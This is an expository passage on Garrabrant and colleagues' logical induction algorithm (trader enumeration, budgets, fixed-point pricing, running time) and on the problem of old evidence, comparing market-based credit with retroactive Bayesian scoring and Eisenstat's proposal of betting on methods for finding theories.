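Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that calculates a logical inductor's prices, although no algorithm can calculate when the inductor will recognise a given theorem. Their algorithm simulates a market that every polynomial-time trader eventually joins, and each day it searches for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. One can follow every step and see how a proof changes a credence, but explaining why a credence has a particular value is much harder.

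### Listing every efficient trader

The algorithm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no general method can determine whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard workaround, which is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial, such as n² + 5. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order in that time, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that entry makes no trades that day. No entry can exceed its time limit, and every polynomial-time trader is on the list because its program is paired somewhere with a large enough polynomial.

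The list is infinite, so the trader in place k joins on day k. A trader that could exploit the market could still do so after a late start, because the missed days change its total by a fixed amount and its possible profits would still grow without limit.

Each order has to be a formula, because the number of shares depends on prices that the algorithm hasn't chosen yet. A Python version of the algorithm builds these formulas from constants, prices, sums, products, maximums and reciprocals. One sample order for the sentence "Socrates is a man" calculates 8 − 10p, where p is the price, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. It buys a full share at 70 cents or less, makes no trade at 80 cents, and sells a full share at 90 cents or more. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that an order for one sentence may also depend on the prices of others. The trader that compares Goldbach's conjecture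 with its double negation has to use orders of this kind.

### Budgets

The algorithm gives every trader a budget before adding its order to the rest. Without budgets, a reckless trader might lose money as fast as a good one makes it, and the market would then break even against the combined orders while the good trader exploited it.

Suppose a trader has a budget of $1. In one plausible world it has already lost 60 cents, and today's order could lose another 80 cents there. The trader has only 40 cents left in that world, so the algorithm halves the whole order. The algorithm does the same calculation for every plausible world and applies the largest cut. From the next day on, it ignores this trader at this budget.

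Some traders need a budget of more than $1 before they start to profit, and nobody knows in advance how much they need. The algorithm therefore enters each trader once for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k with a budget of b dollars by a weight of 2^−(k+b). Trader 1 has a weight of 1/4 with a budget of $1 and 1/8 with a budget of $2, while trader 3 with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/32. Adding up all these weighted orders gives a combined trader that can never lose more than $2.

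If any polynomial-time trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too. An exploiting trader's possible losses are bounded, so a large enough budget never restricts its trades. Its possible profits grow without bound even after the algorithm multiplies them by a tiny weight, and all the other traders together can cost the combined trader at most $2. The algorithm therefore satisfies the logical induction criterion as long as the combined trader doesn't exploit the market.

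### Prices that leave nothing to gain

Each day the algorithm has the combined trader's order as a formula and must choose the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices exist by defining an adjustment that applies to any list of prices. The adjustment raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. Adding a number of shares to a price in dollars makes no economic sense, but it is mathematically valid.

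By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices is a point in such a cube, with one dimension for each sentence, and the adjustment is continuous because the orders are. So there is a list of prices that the adjustment doesn't change. At those prices, the combined trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for a full dollar, or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit.

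The theorem doesn't show how to find the prices, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain no more than 2^−n dollars on day n. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and 12.5 cents on the third, so the trader's total gain can't exceed $1. The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any polynomial-time trader. For the sample order on Socrates, the Python search returns a price of 4/5, at which the trader buys and sells nothing.

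This search treats the sentences as unrelated, so it guards against gains even in a world where "A and B" is true and A is false. The truth tables and the proved theorems affect the algorithm only through the budgets, which depend on the plausible worlds. No step raises the price of a sentence in response to a proof. The proof removes the risk of buying the sentence, so budgets no longer restrict its buyers, and it guarantees a loss to anyone who sells the sentence for less than a dollar. If no trader orders a sentence, its price is 0. In a trial run of the Python program, with traders that dealt in another sentence, "Socrates is a man" still had a credence of 0 after the program received it as an observation.

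### A market with two traders

Consider a market with only two traders, ignoring their weights. At price p, one orders 0.8 − p shares of a sentence and the other orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order means selling. Call them the 0.8 trader and the 0.3 trader. Their combined order is

(0.8 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 1.1 − 2p,

which is zero at a price of 0.55. The 0.8 trader then buys 0.25 shares, and the 0.3 trader sells 0.25. If somebody proves the sentence, each share is worth a dollar, so the 0.8 trader gains 0.25 × 0.45 = $0.1125 and the 0.3 trader loses the same amount. If somebody refutes it, the 0.3 trader gains $0.1375 at the other's expense.

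Brouwer's adjustment doesn't help find this price, because repeating it would move a price of 0.5 to 0.6, then back to 0.5, and so on forever.

Gains and losses affect later prices because each trader has a limited budget. Suppose the budget is 15 cents (the real algorithm uses whole dollars). Until the first sentence is proved or disproved, there is a plausible world in which the 0.8 trader has lost 13.75 cents, so it can risk only 1.25 cents more. Now suppose the first sentence is proved, and both traders place the same kind of order for a second sentence. The 0.3 trader has 3.75 cents left. It risks 1 − p dollars on each share it sells, so it can sell at most 0.0375/(1 − p) shares. The other trader orders 0.8 − p shares, and the two amounts match at a price of about 0.68.

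| Sentence | Money left to the 0.8 trader | Money left to the 0.3 trader | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 cents | 15 cents | 0.55 |
| Second, after a proof of the first | 26.25 cents | 3.75 cents | 0.68 |
| Third, after a proof of the second | 30 cents | 0 | 0.80 |

The price has moved towards the truth, although neither trader changed its rule. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes logical inductors as placing higher weights on algorithms that have done well so far, which is broadly right, but the weights in this construction never change. A winning trader can risk more money than before, while its losing opponents drop out. Winning doesn't increase the size of its orders unless its formula makes them grow with its wealth.

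If these are the only traders, the price cannot rise above 0.80, even if every later sentence is a theorem. Suppose a third trader joins and orders 1 − p shares. The price rises to 0.90, where the 0.8 trader sells the newcomer a tenth of a share and loses one cent each time somebody proves a sentence. It has 30 cents to lose, so it drops out after thirty more theorems, and the price rises to 1. The 0.8 trader delays this improvement because the money it won earlier from a worse trader keeps it in the market longer.

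### How slowly it runs

Early prices are partly arbitrary. In the two-trader market, any price from about 0.23 to 0.84 satisfies the 50-cent limit on the first day, and the algorithm chooses whichever comes first in its list of fractions. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and the price must be within about that amount of 0.55.

The search for prices is too slow to be practical. Suppose the day's orders mention only twenty sentences, and the algorithm tries only prices in whole cents. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices, and for each list the algorithm may have to check about a million combinations of truth values. The number of lists grows exponentially with the number of sentences, and because the limit halves each day, the algorithm must try ever finer fractions. The budgets add more computation, because the formula for a budgeted order also grows exponentially with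 the number of sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". They don't give a figure because the running time depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the fractions. They expect a trade-off between how fast a logical inductor runs and how many days its prices take to settle, but leave the size of that trade-off an open question.

The proof implies a limit on each trader's winnings. The combined trader is always less than $1 ahead, and the other traders' combined losses can set it back by at most $2. Trader k with a budget of b dollars must therefore always be less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For trader 1 with a budget of $1, the limit is $12. For trader 1,000 with the same budget, it is about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars. If only that trader exploited some pattern, it could earn ten cents a day for longer than the universe has existed without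 coming near the limit.

This limits money but sets no deadline, because a trader that has risked its whole budget must wait for a proof before it can safely bet again. So someone inspecting the market on a given day has no general way to tell whether a sentence's price reflects a pattern the market has learned or is left over from the market's arbitrary starting point.

There is also no way to speed up the algorithm's work on a particular question. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture can decide to study even numbers and primes, but the algorithm has no mechanism for focusing on relevant topics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that faster programs might apply the same idea to a limited field, using a small set of simple traders and approximating the prices. In 2016 nobody had tested whether this would work.

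### Sentences as numbers

The algorithm receives no information about what its sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues number the basic sentences, so on a given day the algorithm might learn that #92305 or #19666 is true and that #8517 is false. Its prices come to reflect whichever theory the theorem-proving program uses, such as arithmetic or set theory. The numbered items could also be non-mathematical, such as the bits of a webcam image, in which case the algorithm would learn to predict what the camera will show.

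Whatever the prices reflect about prime numbers must therefore come from the traders. The list contains every program, so nobody has to write a trader that treats #92305 as a statement about primes. Some programs happen to handle such numbers in a way that fits arithmetic, and these do well in the market. This explains how success is possible without built-in understanding, but not what the successful programs have in common or how someone without the whole list could find one.

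Garrabrant and colleagues offer what they describe as speculation about why the method works. They emphasise three features:

- It combines advice from many sources to assign a probability to every logical claim, which merges Solomonoff's approach to prediction with the logician Haim Gaifman's work on probabilities for sentences.
- Each source can be small. In most methods of this kind, the experts make predictions of their own, but a trader only has to correct one fault in the existing prices, as the trader that compares Goldbach's conjecture with its double negation does.
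- The orders are continuous, so suitable prices always exist, even for sentences about the prices themselves.

The second feature seems to explain the most. A market can satisfy many complicated logical relationships at once, even though each trader tracks only one. But it also means that the reasons for a price may not exist anywhere in the market. For example, a trader may help set the price of Goldbach's conjecture only because some other sentence was priced too low.

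### Which traders did the work?

In the two-trader market, 0.55 is the price at which the traders' orders balance. It isn't either trader's estimate, since one would stop buying at 0.80 and the other would stop selling at 0.30. Two traders ordering 0.6 − p and 0.5 − p would produce the same price, so we cannot infer from the price a reason for giving the sentence a credence of 0.55.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* contrasts logical induction with a method that estimates a mathematical quantity from arguments about it. Such a method might first treat two quantities as independent, then revise its estimate when someone supplies an argument that they are related. That argument would explain why the estimate changed, whereas a price in a logical inductor may change because a trader ran out of money after losing bets on other sentences.

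The theorems about logical inductors don't identify which traders corrected the prices either. The proof of provability induction describes a trader that buys underpriced theorems one at a time. That trader is on the algorithm's list, but the theorem shows only that it cannot go on making money forever. A quite different trader may have corrected the prices long before, leaving this one nothing to earn.

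The algorithm is computable, so somebody could in principle record every trader's orders and balance, but a trader's profits are a poor guide to its influence. For the third sentence in the table, the 0.8 trader's order alone fixes the price at 0.80, even though the trader buys and sells nothing and makes no profit.

A better test would be to remove a trader and run the market again. In the two-trader market, this would show what each trader contributes. In the full algorithm, every trader appears on the list infinitely many times, because one can pair its program with ever larger polynomials. Removing one entry leaves its duplicates in place, and removing every trader that behaves the same way would require identifying them all, which no algorithm can do in general. The record would contain all the facts about how the prices arose, but picking out the ones that explain a particular price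 would still be difficult.

### The leading hypothesis in Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical induction should be judged against Solomonoff induction, since both are ideals rather than practical tools. Their algorithm is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but what it has learned is harder to explain.

Suppose that the data are the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. One hypothesis is that the digits come from a fair coin, and another is that they alternate. Solomonoff induction gives a hypothesis a prior probability that halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for it. If the coin hypothesis takes 5 bits and the alternating hypothesis takes 10, their priors are in the ratio of 32 to 1. The alternating hypothesis gives every observed digit a probability of 1, and the coin hypothesis gives each a probability of 1/2. Multiplying each prior by the probability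 of the data gives the following:

| Digits seen | Score of "fair coin" | Score of "alternating" | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | Coin, by 32 to 1 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | Tie |
| 15 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,024 | Alternating, by 1,024 to 1 |

We can tell which of these hypotheses is ahead, by how much, and which digits gave it the lead. This is not a full explanation, because nobody can compute the scores of all possible hypotheses, and the best one might be a long program that no human could understand. But each hypothesis makes its own predictions about all the data, so its score depends only on its length and how well those predictions fit.

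A trader in a logical inductor has no such score. Its profit depends on the prices, and therefore on which other traders are in the market. The 0.8 trader followed the same rule throughout, and every sentence was true, but it gained 11.25 cents on the first sentence, 3.75 cents on the second and nothing on the third. After the newcomer arrived, it began to lose a cent at a time.

In their discussion of old evidence, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor "invents" its theories by "sheer brute force", going through every polynomial-time method of finding patterns in data. They contrast this with the difficult scientific work Einstein did to invent general relativity. The algorithm requires no such work, because any efficient trading strategy based on the theory is already on its list before the first day of trading.

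## Why a market gives no credit for known facts (2016 to 2018)

The last of the 17 properties that Garrabrant and colleagues listed concerns old evidence. When a reasoner with limited computing power thinks of a theory that neatly explains known anomalies, those anomalies should count in the theory's favour. A perfect Bayesian never needs to go back to old evidence in this way, they note, because she tests every possible hypothesis against the evidence from the beginning. People think of hypotheses late and with difficulty, so facts they already know often strongly support a good new one.

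Garrabrant and colleagues first call their results on this property "interesting but unclear", and later claim that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in "a weak sense". Over time, an inductor gets better at finding patterns in data it already has, and it uses those patterns in its new predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues think a strong solution would have to explain how to generate new scientific theories.

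This weak solution lets a trader use old data but gives it no credit for fitting them, and Glymour's question was about credit. A trader can fit a curve to a century of observations of Mercury and then bet on where the planet will be next year. The old observations determine what it bets on, but it wins nothing for having fitted them.

In a 2018 essay on what makes an explanation technical, Demski argued that logical inductors are in one sense worse off than Bayesians with old evidence. A Bayesian can answer Glymour by scoring new hypotheses on old data, which a market cannot do.

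### Retroactive scoring

The Bayesian's answer takes Solomonoff induction as the right ideal. Nobody can compute it, so an actual reasoner approximates it with the few hypotheses she has thought of. When she thinks of another, she should correct her approximation for having left it out. She does this by retroactive scoring, which gives the new hypothesis the probability it would have had if she had considered it from the start. That probability is its prior times the probability it assigns to all past data.

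*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends this rule for old evidence. It uses the prior from Solomonoff induction, 2^−K(H), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program for H.

Glymour's argument doesn't rule out scoring a hypothesis retroactively, because the score uses the probability that the hypothesis itself gives to the known evidence E, as does the classical solution that Howson favoured. The reasoner's credences change because she has repaired a poor approximation, not because she has conditionalized on a fact she already knew.

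*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) defends old evidence on related grounds. It objects that Glymour considered a single hypothesis, whereas Bayesians usually compare two or more, and concludes that Mercury's orbit strongly supports general relativity. But a scientist who uses her present credences gives E a probability of 1 under every theory, so E favours none of them. The comparison works only if each theory has its own probability for E, as in retroactive scoring.

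Anyone can invent a hypothesis to fit the data, and the simplicity prior is meant to deal with this problem. Suppose the data are twenty irregular digits, each 0 or 1. As before, let the fair-coin hypothesis take 5 bits. A rival hypothesis that lists the digits takes 20 bits, plus perhaps 10 more for the instruction to print them.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
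| Fair coin | 2^−5 | 2^−20 | 2^−25 |
| List of the twenty digits | 2^−30 | 1 | 2^−30 |

The list fits the data perfectly but still loses by 32 to 1. Each digit it memorises doubles the probability it gives to the data but halves its prior, so memorising doesn't improve its score. If the digits had alternated instead, the 10-bit alternating hypothesis would have scored 2^−10 and beaten the coin by 32,768 to 1. Under this rule, old evidence strongly supports a theory only if the theory is much shorter than the data it accounts for.

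### What a share in a known fact costs

Once the deductive process has listed a fact, the price of a share in it approaches a dollar, the most the share can pay. A trader that arrives later with a theory that implies the fact can therefore make almost nothing by buying the share. If the price is still 99 cents, the trader can make a cent, but so can any trader that reads the list, whatever theory it uses.

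This is the extreme case of a general rule that what a trader can earn from a true theorem depends on what prices already reflect. Demski illustrated the rule with the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in 14 of the whole numbers near a million is prime. A share in "this number is prime" is therefore worth about 7 cents on average. If such shares cost 5 cents, a trader that uses the theorem can make about 2 cents on each. If they already cost 7 cents, it makes nothing. If prices also reflect the fact that even numbers above 2 are never prime, shares in odd numbers will cost about 14 cents. A trader that still values them at 7 cents and sells them for 10 will lose about 4 cents on each.

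Demski also discussed mathematicians who study a sequence they already know how to calculate. The Catalan numbers count, among other things, the ways to arrange n pairs of brackets so that every bracket closes properly. They begin 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and anyone can find more by listing the arrangements and counting them. There is also a formula, (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!), which gives 42 when n is 5. A Bayesian who knows the definition is already certain of every term, so she cannot say what the formula adds. In a market, a trader that uses the formula can bet correctly on the fiftieth term long before anyone could count that far, which explains the formula's value. But the trader earns nothing for matching the first ten terms if everybody has already counted them, even though that match may be what convinced the mathematician who found the formula.

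A theory may also be a sentence H with its own price, and the criterion doesn't require old evidence to raise that price either. Suppose the deductive process has already listed E and now adds "H implies E". By the truth table for implication, "H implies E" is true in every world where E is true, so the new entry rules out no plausible worlds. Garber avoided this difficulty by giving implication its own symbol. A logical inductor can have a similar sentence, such as "there is a proof of E from H", and some traders may buy H when that sentence appears, but the criterion doesn't require them to.

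The result is different if the new entry is "H implies not-E". E is true in every plausible world, so H is now false in all of them, and its price must fall to 0. Known facts can therefore refute a theory in this market, but the criterion doesn't guarantee that they will support one.

### Ten known facts

Suppose a new theory gives probability 1 to each of ten known facts, and its only serious rival treats each as a fair coin toss. Retroactive scoring multiplies the odds on the new theory by 2 for each fact, or by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in all, while the market leaves them unchanged.

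The second figure needs a market in which "odds" has a clear meaning, and Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, describe one. Garrabrant and colleagues name it as a close forerunner of their own. Every participant follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that makes money grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a share costs m and a participant gives the event probability p, she stakes the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her money on the event, or (m − p)/m against it if p is below m. Two results follow:

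- The price is the average of the participants' probabilities, weighted by how much money each has.
- When the event happens, each participant's money is multiplied by p/m. When it doesn't, her money is multiplied by (1 − p)/(1 − m).

This is Bayes' theorem with money in place of credence. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 participants, each of whom kept to a fixed probability for an event, over 15 rounds in which the event happened 10 times. By the end, most of the money had moved to participants whose probabilities were close to 2/3, almost exactly as a Bayesian's credences would have.

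Suppose one participant, the newcomer, bets according to the new theory, and another, the rival, bets according to the competing theory. The newcomer starts with one dollar for every 1,024 the rival has. Shares in the ten known facts cost a dollar each, and both participants are certain of them, so p/m = 1/1 and no money changes hands. For a fresh prediction, the newcomer's p is 1 and the rival's is 1/2. If it comes true, the newcomer's money doubles relative to the rival's, whatever the price was.

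| Fresh successes | Odds with retroactive scoring | Credence in the next prediction | Odds in the market | Price of the next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.5005 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.985 | 1 to 32 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.9995 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.9999995 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.9995 |

With retroactive scoring, the new theory draws level with its rival as soon as somebody thinks of it, but in the market it first needs ten new successes. Its odds in the market always stay 1,024 times lower than under retroactive scoring, though after twenty successes this hardly affects the predictions.

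A logical inductor doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because its traders don't have to reinvest their winnings and may bet only on small errors in the prices. But they too can earn money only by trading at each day's prices.

### A delay that costs a limited amount

A clever trader can make only a limited profit from a market that ignores ten good pieces of evidence, even though the new theory is right and the market undervalues its predictions. Suppose an outsider buys one share in each fresh prediction, which is too little to affect the prices in the table. The outsider makes almost 50 cents on the first share, 25 cents on the eleventh and a twentieth of a cent on the twenty-first. The total profit is $4.62 on the first ten shares and 63 cents on all the later ones, even if the theory goes on being right forever.

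Exploitation requires unlimited possible gains, so a total of $5.25 doesn't violate the logical induction criterion. If the price had stayed at 50 cents, the outsider's gains would have had no limit. The criterion rules that out, provided that an efficient trader can work out the theory's predictions and the deductive process eventually settles them. So the market must eventually learn from the theory's new successes, but it doesn't have to take the old ones into account at the start. With retroactive scoring, the outsider would have made only the 63 cents, so ignoring the old evidence cost the market $4.62.

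Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for their market. They measure errors by log loss, which is one bit for a forecast that gives probability 1/2 to something that happens and zero for a forecast that gives it probability 1. If a participant starts with a share w of the money, the market's total loss never exceeds hers by more than log₂(1/w) bits, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. The newcomer in the example starts with 1/1,025 of the money, so however long the market runs, its total loss exceeds the new theory's by at most about ten bits, the same as the loss from ten coin-toss guesses.

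These figures fit Demski's diagnosis of old evidence, which is that "we suffer, when we try to wrap our heads around what's going on", while the logical inductor doesn't lose bets it could win. He thinks the inductor somehow learns to do the right thing, but the formalism isn't very explicit about how. His diagnosis seems correct about the long run, which is all that the criterion covers. In the short run, the market did lose $4.62 to the outsider, and a reasoner who trusted retroactive scoring would have kept most of it. She could also have justified her new credence by citing the ten facts and the probability that each theory gave them. In the market, the price rises because the newcomer has won some bets, and those bets may be unrelated to the facts that made the theory attractive.

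Demski also thought that logical induction undermines the justification for retroactive scoring. The Bayesian said that a limited reasoner approximates the ideal by adding hypotheses to a list and scoring each as if it had always been there. Logical induction is another way to approximate the ideal, which nobody can compute, and Demski considered it more rigorous. It comes with proofs about how a computable reasoner performs, and it gives a hypothesis no credit for facts that came before it. So a Bayesian can't assume that every good approximation would include retroactive scoring.

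### Reasons to withhold credit

Demski gave the example of a friend who says "I saw that coming" every time the stock market goes up or down. When you ask how, the friend tells a half-plausible story in which recent news pointed that way. After ten such days, retroactive scoring would seem to multiply the odds on the friend's theory by 1,024, compared with the theory that the market moves at random. Nobody should accept this, because the friend would have told an equally good story if prices had moved the other way. If the friend had to name the direction each morning and was only guessing, the chance of ten correct guesses in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

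This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that we could have predicted it. When we score a theory retroactively, it distorts our estimate of the probability that the theory gives to the data. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* warns of a similar error in science: fitting a theory to old evidence may lead people to overestimate how probable the theory made that evidence. An ideal Bayesian doesn't have this bias, and Demski described predicting in advance as a human solution to a human problem.

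The prior can also go wrong. Suppose 1,024 arbitrary theories each give a different set of yes-or-no answers to ten questions. One of them must get all ten right. If a scientist searches through them until she finds it, its success is no evidence for it, because the search would have found a perfect theory whatever the answers were. A strict simplicity prior accounts for this, because picking out one theory in 1,024 takes ten bits, and the penalty of 2⁻¹⁰ cancels the gain of 2¹⁰ from the ten correct answers. But no algorithm can calculate K(H) for every hypothesis, and scientists judge simplicity informally. A scientist who has just found a theory that fits perfectly may think it simpler than it is. Demski thought the case for ignoring old evidence was especially strong when that evidence had biased the search for the theory.

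A reasoner who gives new theories too much credit may keep making the same mistake forever. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) proposed an "open-minded" form of Bayesianism, in which the reasoner reserves some credence for theories nobody has thought of yet and gives part of it to each new theory as it appears. If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis some credence from the start, her predictions are guaranteed to come to agree with it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and De Heide, 2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal lacks this guarantee, because the reasoner could face an endless stream of false theories, each fitted to the data so far.

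Suppose a reasoner is watching someone toss a fair coin. After twenty tosses, she learns of a new theory that gives probability 1 to all twenty results and to heads on the next toss. Even if she gives it a prior of only one in a thousand, its perfect fit multiplies its odds against the fair-coin hypothesis by about a million, to about 1,000 to 1. She is then almost certain of heads. If the coin lands tails, that theory is refuted, but she may then learn of another that fits all twenty-one results and is just as sure about the next one. If this continues, she can be nearly certain before every toss and wrong about half the time, even though she had considered the true hypothesis from the start.

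Sterkenburg and De Heide offer a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of the guarantee. It treats a new theory as if it had given the past data the same probability that the reasoner gave them. The old data then favour neither the theory nor her existing views, so they multiply its odds by 1, as in the market. This is a strong argument for withholding credit, because Sterkenburg and De Heide arrived at the rule without using a market, while trying to ensure that a Bayesian who keeps adding hypotheses would still learn the truth.

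### Reasons to give it

Demski wrote that, despite these dangers, it didn't seem right to rule out updates on old evidence completely, and that he was still puzzled.

One of Demski's readers asked why the date of an observation should matter. If astronomers had first measured Mercury's orbit in 1916, to test Einstein's new theory, the result would have counted heavily in its favour. The theory, the planet and the figure of 43 arcseconds would all have been the same, so it seems arbitrary to give the result no weight because Le Verrier and Newcomb had measured the orbit earlier. Demski agreed that this was a reason not to treat old evidence differently.

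The order does matter when it affects how somebody found the theory or what they claim it predicts, but how serious these problems are varies from case to case. If a theory is definite enough for anyone to calculate its predictions, nobody can adjust them afterwards. Demski gave the example of a fair coin. Anyone who knows a little mathematics can work out that the probability of exactly three heads in five tosses is 10/32, and they will get the same answer before or after the tosses. Einstein's equations were much closer to this than to the friend's stories about the stock market. A market that gives neither of them credit for explaining known facts avoids rewarding the friend's stories, but it also discards the information in Einstein's calculation.

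Withholding credit for known facts can also discourage people from testing a theory, a loss that the $4.62 doesn't include. The ten new tests in the example arrived on their own. In science, somebody usually has to decide to carry out a test, and people spend time and money on theories they already take seriously. If Glymour was right that the British would not have mounted the eclipse expedition of 1919 without the Mercury result, then old evidence helped to produce new evidence. A reasoner who gave general relativity no credit for Mercury might have seen little reason to test it. This problem doesn't affect a logical inductor, which receives its list of facts and never chooses what to investigate, but it would affect a scientist who tried to reason like one.

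Two theories may also make the same predictions about everything anyone will observe from now on, even though only one of them accounts for the ten known facts. Retroactive scoring favours that one by 1,024 to 1. In the market of Kelly bettors, two participants who follow these theories will place the same bets from now on, so their relative wealth will never change. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only good predictions, but it ignores the only evidence for deciding which theory is true.

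### Undoing an update

A reader of Demski's essay asked about a scientist who has known E and considered a theory H for years, and then discovers that H implies not-E. The reader's instinct was that her earlier update on E had been a mistake, and that she should undo it and update on E again using what she now knows about H.

For a less extreme example, suppose the scientist's credence in H was 0.2 before she learned E, and she assumed E had probability 0.5 whether or not H was true. Learning E therefore left her credence at 0.2. Years later she calculates that E has a probability of only 0.05 if H is true.

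1. She undoes the old update, which returns her to the credence of 0.2 that she had before learning E.
2. She replaces the wrong probability with the right one, so P(E|H) is now 0.05. P(E) if H is false stays at 0.5.
3. She conditionalizes on E again. Her new credence in H is (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.02.

This is retroactive scoring for a hypothesis that was already on the list but had the wrong score. On this view, Bayes' theorem is fine and the scientist's old estimate was a poor approximation. She should redo the calculation whenever she notices a new hypothesis or implication. Since she is only correcting an error, she doesn't have to explain the change as a Bayesian update, and there is no problem of old evidence. Demski replied that he would have agreed if he hadn't known about logical induction.

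He thought this answer was too easy given logical induction, which is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should approximate what she can't yet calculate, and so has to explain corrections of this kind. It also treats them differently. H is still refuted if it strictly implies not-E, as the reader expected, but its price doesn't have to fall if it only makes E unlikely. Demski considered this an advantage because it protects the reasoner from a troll.

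The scientist could undo her update because she remembered her earlier credence and could start again from it. A logical inductor also has a record of its earlier prices, which a trader can consult. But the trader can't place an order at those prices, so a trader with a good theory that arrives late can't collect what earlier bets on it would have won. The trader can still bet today on what a search for theories will turn up later, and Eisenstat suggested that this is how a logical inductor comes to use old evidence.

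## Betting on a method for finding theories (2018)

A trader earns nothing by using a new theory to predict facts that are already priced at a dollar. But before anyone has found the theory, a trader can bet on a school of thought, wagering that its way of searching for theories will find one that fits the facts. Demski credits this idea to Eisenstat. If the search succeeds, the theory gains what Demski calls "a benefactor who takes it seriously", because the trader can bet its winnings on the theory's next predictions.

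The bet can make money because the result of the search is new even though the observations are old. Suppose the deductive process has already listed a century of observations of Mercury, and a search goes through every formula of up to 100 symbols, shortest first, until one matches them. The observations already determine whether any formula will match, but nobody knows until the search finishes. A share in "the search will find a match" might cost 30 cents today and pay a dollar next year.

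A match doesn't show that the formula will keep predicting well, because a search that allows long enough formulas can match any record. A trader that backed every match would soon lose its winnings, so it must also take into account how well earlier theories found this way predicted afterwards.

### Eighteen successes in twenty fields

Suppose a procedure always adopts the simplest rule, in some fixed notation, that fits past observations. Scientists have used it in 20 fields, and in 18 of them the chosen rule predicted new observations well. How much should they trust the next rule it chooses?

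A standard answer is Laplace's rule of succession. If you first treat every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then see s successes in n trials, your credence that the next trial will succeed should be (s + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is 19/22, or about 0.86. A market of Kelly bettors gives the same figure if its money is initially spread evenly over the possible success rates.

Now suppose the procedure chooses a theory in a twenty-first field, and that it is the theory from the earlier example, which fits ten known facts and has a rival that treats every fact as a coin toss. Suppose also that the theory's next prediction is certain to come true if the procedure has chosen well, and has an even chance otherwise. The prediction should then cost 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5, or 93 cents. The price was barely above 50 cents when all the money bet on the theory had to come from the theory's own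 winnings.

| Earlier record of the procedure | Trust in its next choice | Price of the new theory's first prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 20 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10 successes in 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 18 successes in 20 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 180 successes in 200 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

This approach handles the friend who always claims to have seen the stock market's moves coming. Anyone who had bet on what his stories implied for the next day would have won about half the time, so a reasoner won't bet on his latest one. It also handles the endless theories that fit every past coin toss. Each soon fails, and after watching a few fail, a reasoner will stop trusting new ones just because they fit the past tosses perfectly. She can learn which kinds of fit have been a good sign, so she doesn't need a general policy of counting or ignoring old evidence.

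The ten known facts helped the procedure to choose the theory, but their number doesn't affect the probability. A theory that fitted ten thousand facts would also get 0.86. A trader can account for the amount of evidence by sorting the earlier cases. Suppose that in 12 of the twenty fields the record was much longer than the rule, and the rule succeeded in all 12. In the other eight, the record was only slightly longer, and the rule succeeded in six. Laplace's rule then gives 13/14, or 0.93, for a theory with a long record and 7/10 for one with a short record.

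One could also sort the fields by subject, or by who did the searching, and each way of sorting would give a different number. Dividing twenty cases like this leaves only a few in each group. A logical inductor has traders for every efficiently computable way of sorting, and its prices come to reflect the traders that make money, but that takes many more than twenty cases.

### The number that Garber assumed

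In Garber's example, learning a single implication raises the scientist's credence in H to 0.75 because of the credences she happened to hold beforehand. In Eisenstat's proposal, her credence is 0.86 because of the 18 successes. Experience can correct a scientist who loses confidence in theories whenever they turn out to fit known facts, because she would keep losing money to traders who had noticed that such theories usually did well.

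She also learns more than Garber's scientist does. If a search has picked H as the simplest rule that fits, H fits and every simpler rule fails. A troll can't mislead her by postponing the calculations for H's simpler rivals, because the search has already done them.

The disadvantage is that Eisenstat's trader needs a series of similar cases. Garber's scientist can respond to an implication unlike any she has seen before, as long as she has some prior opinion about what it would mean.

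### Which bets ever pay out

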